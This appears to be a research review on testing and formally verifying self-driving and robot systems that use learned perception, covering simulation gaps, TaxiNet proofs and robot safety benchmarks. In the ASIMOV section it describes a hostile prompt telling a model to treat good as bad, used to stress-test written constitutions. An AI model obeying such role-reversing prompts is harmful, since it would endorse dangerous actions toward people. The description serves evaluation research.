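In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) re-ran simulated failures on a test track in California. In their scenario, a car running Apollo turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on. VerifAI varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The property required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% violated it.

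The group chose seven settings for the track. Two had failed in simulation (F), three had passed but lay close to failures (M), and two had passed and were surrounded by other passes (S). On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set this up and another half a day for about 25 runs.

| Setting | Closest approach in simulation (m) | Closest approach in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
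|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

When the simulated run had been unsafe, five of the eight track runs were unsafe too (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. When the simulated run had been safe, 14 of 15 track runs were safe (93.3%). The search clearly helped the group find dangerous settings. The percentages are very rough, because all eight runs in the unsafe group come from only two settings. Even if the eight runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% figure would run from about 25% to 92%.

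M3's simulated distance of 5.85 metres was almost the same as S2's, but one of its track runs came within 1.94 metres. The group had marked M3 as marginal because similar settings failed in simulation, and those failures were a better indication of the track result than M3's own simulated distance. A tester who took only simulated failures to the track would have missed this case.

The study provides little evidence about learned perception in particular. The group replayed the track recordings to diagnose the six unsafe runs and blamed perception only for the collision, in which Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs, the planner kept switching between yielding and going first, and in the last, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Since the group diagnosed only the track runs, a failure that appeared both in simulation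 and on the track may have had different causes.

### Why one scenario can end in different ways

In the five track runs of M2, the closest approach varied from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, although the setting was meant to be the same each time. This was partly because the platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended.

Simulated runs can also vary. Fremont and colleagues used the actual timings from four track runs to simulate each run five times with identical settings. They compared the car's paths using the *Skorokhod distance*, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in position or time, with one unit equal to a metre or a second. The distance averaged 5 to 11 between the track runs and the simulations, and was 1 to 4 among the identical simulations. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come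 from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs.

That connection was asynchronous, so neither program waited for the other. If the computer is busy, the driving software may process an image a tenth of a second later than in the previous run. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in that time, and in the street scene from the start of the report it had only about 4 metres to spare. If the car brakes later, every later image also changes, so a small delay can change the outcome.

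This makes the gap harder to measure. If a scenario fails half the time both in a perfect simulator and on the track, one simulated run and one track run will still have different outcomes half the time. If it fails 10% of the time in both, the outcomes will differ 18% of the time. The three safe track runs of F1 and F2 therefore don't prove that the simulator was wrong.

A search adds to the problem because it picks the worst of many runs, and some of those are bad partly by chance. Before booking a track, a tester should rerun each candidate several times and prioritize those that keep failing. A few reruns are much less useful for showing that a scenario rarely fails, since five passes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 45%, with 95% confidence.

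### Hundreds of laps with a model car

Small cars make many more physical tests affordable. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a Donkey Car, an open-source 1:16-scale model car, on an 11-metre indoor track. They built a simulated copy of the car and track and compared three networks that steer directly from camera images.

In each test, the car drove one lap while a program altered every camera image in one of 19 ways, such as blur, noise or fog, at one of five strengths. With three networks, this gave 285 pairs of simulated and physical laps. The alterations were digital in both cases, so the physical car never drove through real fog.

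The group scored each lap by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered, and how early the failure happened. The simulated and real scores matched in 58% of the pairs. The physical car did worse in 27%, and the simulated car did worse in 15%. A similar number of laps had failures, 197 in simulation and 206 on the real track, but the car left the track and couldn't recover in 152 simulated laps and 191 real ones.

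The next table sets these results beside those from the California track. The figure of 180 comes from combining the study's totals.

| | Simulated failures that also failed physically | Simulated passes that also passed physically | All physical runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | 5 of 8 (63%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Stocco and colleagues | About 180 of 197 (91%) | 61 of 86 (71%) | 206 of 285 (72%) |

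The simulator in California looks better at predicting passes, and the model-car simulator looks better at predicting failures, but much of this difference comes from how hard the tests were. The model car failed 72% of its physical laps, so about 72% of failures predicted at random would have been correct, compared with about 26% in California. Both simulators did better than chance on failures and on passes, but their accuracy rates would not carry over to an easier or harder set of tests.

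The 25 settings that passed in simulation but failed on the real track gave false confidence. Stocco and colleagues looked for a way to catch them without repeating every test physically. They ran each network many times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and measured its uncertainty by the spread of its answers. Repeating only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty would have cut the number of physical tests from 86 to 42 and caught 21 of the 25 failures. The group reports that this misses 5%, but that is a share of all 86 tests. The four missed failures are 16% of the 25 failures, and in all four the car left the track for good.

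Under deliberate attacks, simulation overstated the failures instead. The group added a pattern to the images, calculated to push each network's steering to one side. The simulated cars failed in 32 of 36 tests and the physical cars in 22, and no physical car did worse than its simulated copy. The group suggests that noise in real images disrupts the attack.

The study also supports the case against judging a network by its raw outputs. In normal driving, the difference between simulation and reality was statistically significant for the cars' positions on the track but not for their steering angles.

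The group trained separate networks on simulated and real images, so each pair of laps differs in network as well as environment. The physical car also couldn't measure its position, so another network estimated it from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide. That is accurate enough to detect a car leaving the track, but the error could matter in borderline cases.

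### Simulated obstacles in front of a real robot

In *mixed reality*, a real robot moves through a real space while a program adds simulated objects to its sensor data. LESS Lab calls its version world-in-the-loop simulation. In one example, a simulated gate is drawn into a drone's live camera images. If the drone flies into the gate, the tester records a collision, but the drone is undamaged. The group has also built a "haptic suit", a set of small propellers that push on a drone to imitate wind or the weight of a parcel.

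*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) again used a Donkey Car. It compared mixed reality with ordinary simulation, driving around real obstacles, and *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, in which the real car moves but its software receives only simulated sensor data.

They tested two driving systems, a network that steers from camera images and a system that locates obstacles with lidar and then plans a path around them. Neither failed on an easy course. The table gives the failed runs on a harder course, which had obstacles on or just after a bend, and in an unfamiliar room.

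| System and course | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

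The first row shows false alarms, and the next two show false confidence. The same simulator therefore overstated the camera network's failures in one case and understated them in another, so no single safety margin would have corrected it. The false alarms may be partly due to training, because the network was trained only on real images and then tested on rendered ones. Stocco and colleagues avoided that problem by training separate networks for simulation and the real world, but then they could not test the same network in both.

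Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real-world tests in every row. This is promising, but the samples are tiny. Four failures in eight runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

The group also ran an attribution test on the lidar system by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded, so perception errors had caused the real failures. The simulated car's movements were not very accurate either (it turned left with a radius of about 1 metre instead of 1.8), but this didn't cause any failures in the attribution test. The lidar system found obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a trained network, so only the camera results apply directly to learned perception.

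Mixed reality is harder outdoors. The program needs the robot's exact position and heading, or the simulated objects will appear in the wrong place. In the laboratory, four infrared cameras tracked the car to within a millimetre. On a street, an error of one degree in the car's heading would move a simulated pedestrian 20 metres away by about 35 centimetres. The program must also work out which objects block others from view. For lidar, the group kept whichever surface was closer at each point, but for the camera, it drew simulated objects over the image. With that method, a simulated pedestrian who should be behind a parked van would appear in front of it.

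### Rebuilding a real street

Neural reconstruction tries to combine realistic images with the freedom of a simulator. A program fits a model of a scene to recorded images and then generates views from positions the camera never occupied. One popular technique, *Gaussian splatting*, represents the scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. (Developers also use video-generating models as simulators for robot arms.)

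*Cam2Sim* (2026) uses Gaussian splatting inside CARLA. It takes the street layout from OpenStreetMap, locates parked vehicles in the recorded camera or lidar data, and builds a matching CARLA scene. CARLA then simulates the movement, and the splatting model renders the images. In a test with a camera-based driving network, these images looked more like the real ones than CARLA's own graphics did, and the car drove more like it had in the real reference runs.

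This evidence is useful because it covers closed-loop driving as well as image quality. But it comes from a single urban scenario, and driving that is closer to the reference runs doesn't show that failures occur in the same situations. Many dangerous tests also need something that wasn't in the recording, such as a child running into the road, and adding the child to the reconstructed scene brings back the problems of editing images.

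Whatever the simulator, few studies check whether simulated and real tests reach the same verdict. In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 of the 235 studies compared sensor data or perception results, but only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. Image similarity is a poor substitute for those rates. The review points out that better images may not change how a car drives, while a small timing error can change the verdict when the car is close to its braking limit.

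### Starting from real runs

A team can also record a robot in normal operation and look for the scenarios afterwards. In *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Schallau, Schmid and colleagues (2025) did this with three 1:10 scale cars, recording them for about eight minutes as they followed one another around an oval track for 30 laps. A program split the recording into phases of acceleration and braking, classified each phase by features such as speed and position on the track, and checked it against rules in temporal logic.

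The program found 64 cases of a car braking harder than the limit of 3 m/s², mostly in or just before the tighter of the two curves. The cars entered that curve too fast because each followed the one ahead without adjusting to the shape of the track. The program also found 126 violations of a rule that cars must message each other when their speed changes. These led the group to a bug in the code, which sent a message only when a car sped up.

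These failures happened on physical cars, so there is no need to test whether they carry over. The group used simulation only afterwards, to confirm the conditions that caused the hard braking. The method is much less suitable for rare dangers, because a team would have to wait for them to occur, and on a public road those dangers would put people at risk. The method is also untested with learned perception, because the cars got their positions from a motion-capture system.

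## When can a property be proved instead of tested?

Proving a property for every run requires a mathematical description of everything the camera might see, which nobody can write directly. Researchers have tried several substitutes, often testing them on an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre of a runway or taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the *cross-track error*) and the angle between its heading and the centreline (the *heading error*). A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

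### What testing found

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many of the runs started up to eight metres away from it, so the team used a weaker property for them:

F₀,₁₀ G (|cross-track error| ≤ 1.5)

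The property requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline at some moment in the first ten seconds and to stay within that distance for the rest of the 30-second run. The VerifAI toolkit varied the starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft satisfied the property in only 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%.

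The Berkeley researchers didn't know which images Boeing had used for training, so they looked for the causes of TaxiNet's failures by plotting the robustness value against each parameter. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also steered the aircraft off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

TaxiNet's poor performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain, because the images were bright and the markings visible. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it. They repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Since they changed nothing else, this is strong evidence that the shadow was the cause. They also tested the failures they had found by replacing TaxiNet's estimates with the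 true position and heading. The system then always satisfied the property, so the errors came from the network.

The team then retrained the network with the same number of images as before, but chose them differently.

| Training images | Runs that satisfied the property | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random samples of all the tested conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
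| Evenly spread samples of the same conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day. Even the last version typically strayed several metres from the centreline at the crossing, and it did worse on the rest of the runway than the two versions before it. In a separate trial, adding images of the crossing to an existing training set lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%. A team that fixes one fault by retraining therefore has to repeat all its tests. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate isn't good enough for a safety-critical system, and that Boeing did not intend this prototype for deployment.

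### A generator in place of the camera

A later version that passed all 4,000 runs could still fail from untested starting positions. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) wanted to rule out such failures for a smaller network that does the same job. They replaced the camera with a *generator*, a second network that draws a runway image from a few numbers. Connecting its output to the control network's input gives one combined network that turns those numbers into a steering command, so nobody has to describe the images.

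The generator takes four numbers as input, which are the aircraft's cross-track position, its heading error and two *latent variables*. The latent variables have no assigned meaning and account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway.

Verification tools can handle only fairly small networks, so *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) simplified the problem. Colour images of 200 by 360 pixels became grey images of 8 by 16, which reduced each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. A smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, then learned to imitate the original generator. The control network has only two hidden layers of eight units.

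The proof works like this:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the lowest and highest steering commands that the combined network can give for any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables.
3. Use these limits and the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could be in one step later.
4. Mark all cells more than ten metres from the centreline, where the runway ends. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked cell, and repeat this until no new cells are marked.

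If a cell is still unmarked at the end, an aircraft that starts there can't leave the runway. A marked cell may also be safe, because the third step counts the whole of any cell the aircraft might touch. The method wouldn't work on the images themselves, because dividing the brightness of each of the 128 pixels into just two levels would give about 3 × 10³⁸ cells.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells on the runway are near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. The researchers also proved that an aircraft with a heading error below ten degrees reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and never leaves it. No test could show that the aircraft never leaves, because every test ends after a finite time.

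The exact claim is that the aircraft stays within ten metres of the centreline for every start in an unmarked cell and every sequence of latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. Applying this to a real aircraft requires assuming that it moves as the equations predict and that the generator can produce every image the camera might deliver.

The second assumption isn't strictly true even for the images the group used to train the generator. For each training image, they measured the distance to the nearest image the generator can produce, on a scale where turning one white pixel black counts as one. Most of the differences look small, but an exact match is unlikely. The group also narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 after early results showed odd-looking images near the limits. This was sensible, since no camera would take such pictures, and it barely changed the measured distances, but it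 means the researchers partly chose which images count as "every image".

A larger gap is that the training images came from one short stretch of runway, and the group left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof would therefore probably not cover the shadows, dawn light or runway crossing that caused trouble in the VerifAI study.

Later researchers have reduced some of these problems. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* joins several time steps into one large network, so that the calculation has to round up to a larger set of states less often. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, allow for a generator that is slightly wrong. They assume that for every state *s* and every environment ω, there is some latent value *z* with

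‖*h*(*s*, ω) − *g*(*s*, *z*)‖ ≤ ε

Here *h* is the real camera and *g* is the generator. The controller is verified for every generated image and every image within ε of it, on the assumption that the real image is within ε of the generated one. This is much more believable than assuming an exact match, but nobody can check it for every environment, and an unexpected shadow could easily make the two images differ by more than ε.

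Ma and colleagues also save computing time by verifying only a random sample of starting states. If *V* of *N* sampled starts are provably safe for a fixed number of steps, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of all starts that are safe is at least

*V*/*N* − √( ln(2/δ) / 2*N* )

If all 1,000 sampled starts are verified, the formula gives 95.7% at 95% confidence. Reaching 99.9% would take about 1.8 million verified starts. The formula is cautious. The standard calculation for zero failures gives 99.7% from the same 1,000 starts. The result combines testing and proof, since it is statistical about where the aircraft starts but covers the worst case among the images. The group applied the method to simulated landings and to lane following, both in simulation and with a small physical car.

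### Proving a limit on the error

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, also use a generator, but they prove something about the perception network alone. They didn't try the method on TaxiNet. Their network estimates a car's distance from a lane marking in AirSim, a driving simulator. For each cell *B* of distances *d* and angles θ, they try to prove that

for every (*d*, θ) in *B*: |*P*(*G*(*d*, θ)) − *d*| < 0.25

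The generator *G* draws the image, and the perception network *P* uses it to estimate the distance. The claim is that the estimate is always within 25 centimetres of the true distance. The images have 16 by 16 pixels. The generator has two hidden layers of 64 units, and the perception network has one. A second experiment allowed a gap of varying width in the lane marking and an error of up to 50 centimetres.

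| Result for the cell | Unbroken marking | Marking with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 218 (55%) | 89 (37%) |
| Counterexample found | 56 (14%) | 88 (36%) |
| Undecided | 126 (32%) | 65 (27%) |

The first experiment took 208 hours. Each counterexample gives a distance and an angle that show where the car was when the network failed, so engineers can generate more training images for that position.

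As Serrano and colleagues stress, each proof covers an infinite set of images. In the first experiment, though, the generator draws exactly one image for each distance and angle, so the proofs cover every position in a cell but only one appearance of the road, without rain, wear or changes in light. The second experiment adds one kind of variation. The share of proved cells fell even though the permitted error had doubled, but the network and the range of positions were also different, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

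A limit on the estimation error also doesn't establish that the car stays in its lane. That requires a proof that the controller can tolerate errors of that size, as in work on perception contracts.

### Simulators, cameras and learned conditions

A learned generator can leave out features of real images, and it is hard to know which ones. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, propose using the simulator itself. A simulator is a program, so in principle another program can translate it, together with the perception network, into one logical formula:

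for every *s* in *S*: Φ(*s*, *p*(*g*(*s*)))

Here *s* is a complete list of simulator settings, *g* renders the image, *p* is the perception network and Φ is the property. The settings include the pedestrians' positions, so Φ can refer to the right answer without anyone defining what a pedestrian looks like. A proof would cover every image the simulator can produce, but it would still assume that the simulator includes everything important on a real street.

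The group proved such a property for a toy driving problem. A realistic simulator could have thousands or even millions of settings, and its rendering code would also have to be part of the formula. Other researchers use simpler geometry. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that builds a scene from triangles and models an ideal pinhole camera. It groups camera positions that produce identical images, so it checks each image only once. The method took about an hour for artificial roads with up to 800 triangle edges, although a refined version handles much larger problems.

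*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, the Audi study from the start of the report, avoids generating images. Its extra learned component recognises a condition such as "the road bends right" from the values in the network's last layers, so the proof covers only those layers and the network can be any size. The proof shows that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the extra component reports a right-hand bend, provided the values stay within the range recorded during training.

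The researchers proved this for a network they studied with data from a section of Germany's A9 motorway. They couldn't prove the more useful property that the network never suggests going straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the extra component was hardly better than random guessing, probably because a network that learns to output a waypoint discards unneeded information before its last layers.

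The proof assumes that the internal values stay within the recorded range and that the extra component detects every right-hand bend. A simple monitor can check the first assumption while the car is driving and warn when a value falls outside the range. This is an advantage over the generator methods, whose main assumption is about images that nobody has seen. The second assumption has no such check. If the component misses some bends, the proof does not cover them, and only a statistical guarantee remains.

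### A table of errors in place of the network

Boeing's TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, which makes it far larger than the networks in the generator proofs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analyse it by replacing both the camera and the network with confusion matrices, much as the Caltech group did for pedestrian detection. They sorted the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three, then counted TaxiNet's answers on 11,108 images from Boeing. These are the results for heading:

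| True heading | Estimated as left | Estimated as straight | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The group combined these percentages with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion into a Markov chain. The program PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway by moving more than eight metres from the centreline, and the probability that its heading error exceeds 35 degrees.

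In the published model, nearly all of the risk of leaving the taxiway within three steering decisions comes from one sequence of small mistakes. The aircraft starts on the centreline and heads straight along it. TaxiNet often misclassifies this as a slight turn to the left, so there is a 27% chance that the controller steers right. The aircraft is then right of centre and pointing right. There is a 20% chance that the controller holds the wheel straight instead of correcting, and then a 17% chance that it does so again, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.9% for the whole sequence.

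Extending the calculation to 29 decisions gives the aircraft about a 21% chance of leaving the taxiway and about a 25% chance of turning too far. These figures are a poor guide to the real aircraft because the model is so coarse that one wrong decision can move the aircraft a whole position class. They are more useful for comparing designs and finding the errors that matter most.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model to assess a *run-time guard*, which rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They looked for patterns in TaxiNet's internal values that accompany errors of more than one metre or five degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system discards it and takes another. About 82% of images pass, and on those images accuracy rises from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. With the guard, the probability of leaving the taxiway within three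 decisions falls to about 0.4%.

If the guard rejects ten images in a row, the system aborts. The model treats each image as independent of the last, so the predicted probability of ten straight rejections is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if the guard rejects an image because of a shadow, the next image will almost certainly contain the same shadow. The system could therefore abort much more often than the model predicts.

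The table itself is also somewhat uncertain. The group calculated confidence intervals, but the program couldn't get beyond three decisions in two hours, and the calculation treats errors that never occurred in the data as impossible. For example, in the 398 images of an aircraft on the far left, TaxiNet never placed it to the right of the centreline, but with 95% confidence this rules out only error rates above about 0.75%.

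This method supports a claim about runs of the modelled system rather than about all images: in every run, whatever images the system receives, the chance of an error at each step is the one in the table. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that this assumes images in operation are independent draws from the same fixed distribution as the 11,108 images. The VerifAI study gives good reason to doubt that assumption, because TaxiNet's errors there depended on the time of day and could persist for a whole run.

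### Splitting the task by conditions

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by dividing Boeing's images into a bright set and a dark set, each with its own error table. For comparison, it also analyses a pooled version, which behaves as if the lighting were chosen again at random at every step.

Pooling error rates across lighting conditions can make the calculated risk too low. Suppose a network misreads 0.1% of images in bright light and 10% in the dark, and three misreadings in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If misreadings are independent within each condition, the chance that any three consecutive images are all misread is 0.1% in the dark and practically zero in bright light. If half of all trips are in the dark, the average is 0.05%. The pooled error rate is about 5%, and cubing it gives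 0.013%, about a quarter of the true figure. The pooled calculation is too low because it treats misreadings as independent across all images, when real light stays much the same from one image to the next.

The paper also gives a proof rule that bounds the probability of an error when conditions change in any order, such as when clouds pass over, so a tester doesn't need to know how often the light changes. The bound still assumes that each table holds within its condition. "Bright" includes both noon, when the original TaxiNet did very well, and a clear afternoon with the aircraft's shadow in view, so a tester may need more than two tables. Each extra split leaves fewer images per table and makes the percentages less certain.

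Mitra and colleagues describe a follow-up to the TaxiNet analysis that no longer uses probabilities. It starts from a network that could output any estimate, then works out a condition on sequences of estimates that would keep the aircraft safe. The guarantee holds for every network whose estimates meet this condition. One version of the condition depends only on the network's estimates, not on the aircraft's true position, so a monitor can check it while the aircraft is moving.

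### When a proof is worth the effort

Trying to prove that the original TaxiNet met its safety property would have been pointless, because the system failed 45% of its runs. A proof becomes useful when tests have stopped finding failures and the remaining doubt is about what happens between the tested points. If a fault affected starts in only one of the 16,384 cells, 4,000 random runs would have about a 22% chance of hitting it, while the method of Katz and colleagues checks every cell. The method works well here because position and heading are two numbers with known limits.

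A proof gives much less assurance about conditions that nobody thought to include. The researchers using VerifAI hadn't set out to test shadows, but it found the shadow problem because X-Plane draws them. A generator draws shadows only if its training images contained them, so it makes sense to test in a detailed simulator first and then train the generator on images that include the conditions in which failures occurred. After the proof, testers can take new images at known positions and measure how far each image is from the nearest one the generator can produce. A large distance means the proof doesn't cover that situation, and finding this out takes one labelled image instead of a complete run.

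Retraining is a practical obstacle because a proof applies to only one version of a network. Mitra and colleagues list how to transfer proofs from one version to the next as an open question. The calculation in *Generate and Verify* took 208 hours, even though its network had a single hidden layer of 64 units. A team that retrained every week would replace its network before a calculation of that length finished.

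Networks with billions of parameters are far too large for these tools. For a car in a city, it is more realistic to prove only that the planner and controller are safe if the network meets a perception contract, and to test whether it does.

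## How are robots tested when no rulebook covers their tasks?

The Virginia group could take its rules from the state's driving code, but no similar code forbids a kitchen robot to put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such common-sense requirements *semantic safety* and notes that it is hard to list them all.

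Many newer robots also accept open-ended commands. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In some robots, a vision-language model plans the steps and calls the VLA to carry out each one. Testers can't write a formula in advance for every command a user might give, so they draw safety properties from accident records, engineering standards, the user's words and the output of language models.

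### Questions from photographs and hospital reports

Sermanet and colleagues built Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark from two kinds of real data. One is a collection of ordinary home and office images, recorded by mobile robots and by people wearing cameras. The group made these scenes dangerous in three steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, suggests an edit, such as "add a small child next to the robot".
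2. Imagen 3, an image generator, makes the edit.
3. Gemini invents several contexts for the new image and writes neutral, desirable and undesirable instructions for each. It also writes rules against the undesirable ones.

In one example, a child watches a recycling robot sort trash, and the robot is told to ignore the child and crush the trash with its gripper. The right answer can depend on the context. For example, grasping a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

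The other source is a US system that collects injury reports from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. Gemini turned reports from 2023 into situations told by the injured person. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the instruction is to forget to use the guard.

Testers then ask a model whether each instruction is undesirable and compare its answers with human votes. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time across the benchmark. On the hospital questions, it scored 89.7% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.6%, while random guessing scored 49.2%.

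The group also tried adding a *constitution*, a list of written rules, to the model's prompt. The best one averaged 84.3% across two tests. In one, the model answers normally, and in the other, the prompt tells it to treat good as bad while still obeying its constitution. This average doesn't measure the same thing as the 83.6%, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

| | Normal prompt | Prompt that reverses good and bad | Average |
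|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Best constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The constitution therefore helps a great deal against a hostile prompt but adds only about four points in normal use. That comparison is inexact because a model with a constitution is asked a different question, whether the instruction violates the rules. This constitution is also about 300,000 characters long, so few people would read it before approving it.

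The benchmark contains 2.9 million instructions but only 1,140 human labels. Some of the generated picture questions can be answered from the text alone. To test whether models use the image, the group wrote extra questions such as "place finger under this", where the answer depends on what "this" refers to in the image.

### Closer to the robot's own actions

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a second version with harder questions, and tests models that were current in September 2025.

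| Task | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge how a proposed action affects safety | The same scenarios | 74% for the top models |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | The same scenarios | 66% for the top models |
| Find the last moment when a humanoid robot could prevent an injury | 287 generated videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of videos |
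| Point only to objects that the robot's limits allow it to handle | 164 generated images | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

Models score lower on questions about actions than on questions about situations. In the last task, the prompt might state that each arm can carry 10 kg, that objects from 10 to 20 kg need both arms, and that heavier ones are off limits. The model has to judge each object's weight from a picture. Gripper limits caused the most violations.

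Gemini 2.5 Pro's timing error averaged about 0.75 seconds, which is less reassuring than it sounds because a robot that acts even slightly after the last possible moment can't prevent the injury.

Five people rated each written scenario and each video, and the group discarded items on which they disagreed too much. Discarding them makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline cases, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would judge the ambiguous situations that are common in homes.

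In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the test measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. A working robot has to make these decisions, so the test is closer to real use than questions about pictures are.

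### From a command to a requirement

Engineers usually use hazard analysis to work out what a particular robot must do, since a benchmark score can't show this. But a household robot that accepts any command has no complete list of functions to analyse. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the command instead. Its main example is delivering hot soup while a child is playing.

1. A parser picks out the parts of the command that could affect risk, such as "child" and "delivery".
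2. A program looks these up in a rule base written by experts, which lists the child as unpredictable and able to move sideways quickly, and the delivery as needing stability.
3. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, works out how up to three such factors could combine. In this case, the child darts out, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills and scalds the child.
4. The program finds relevant clauses in standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, and adds the robot's physical limits. From these, the model writes a *functional safety requirement*, which states what the robot must do to avoid the hazard.

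The resulting requirement limits how hard the robot may brake when it is carrying something hot and a collision is possible. A tester could write it in temporal logic:

G((carryingHot ∧ collisionRisk) → deceleration ≤ A_safe)

This discovery is useful because stopping at once, the standard remedy, causes the injury. But the requirement isn't enough on its own. A robot moving at 1 m/s needs 25 centimetres to stop at 2 m/s² but 1 metre at 0.5 m/s², so a robot that brakes gently enough to keep the soup in the bowl may still hit the child. Engineers would also have to limit its speed, to about 0.7 m/s if it has half a metre to stop at 0.5 m/s². ARGOS leaves such numbers to a later stage of engineering.

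Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazards. Gemini 3 Pro and human evaluators both rated these above the hazards that DeepSeek produced from either a plain prompt or one that guided it through the physics step by step. The group again used a language model to judge the finished requirements. These ratings are reasonable evidence that the descriptions are clear and plausible, but they don't establish that a robot meeting the requirements would hurt fewer people. Checking the hazards against real accident reports would be a stronger test.

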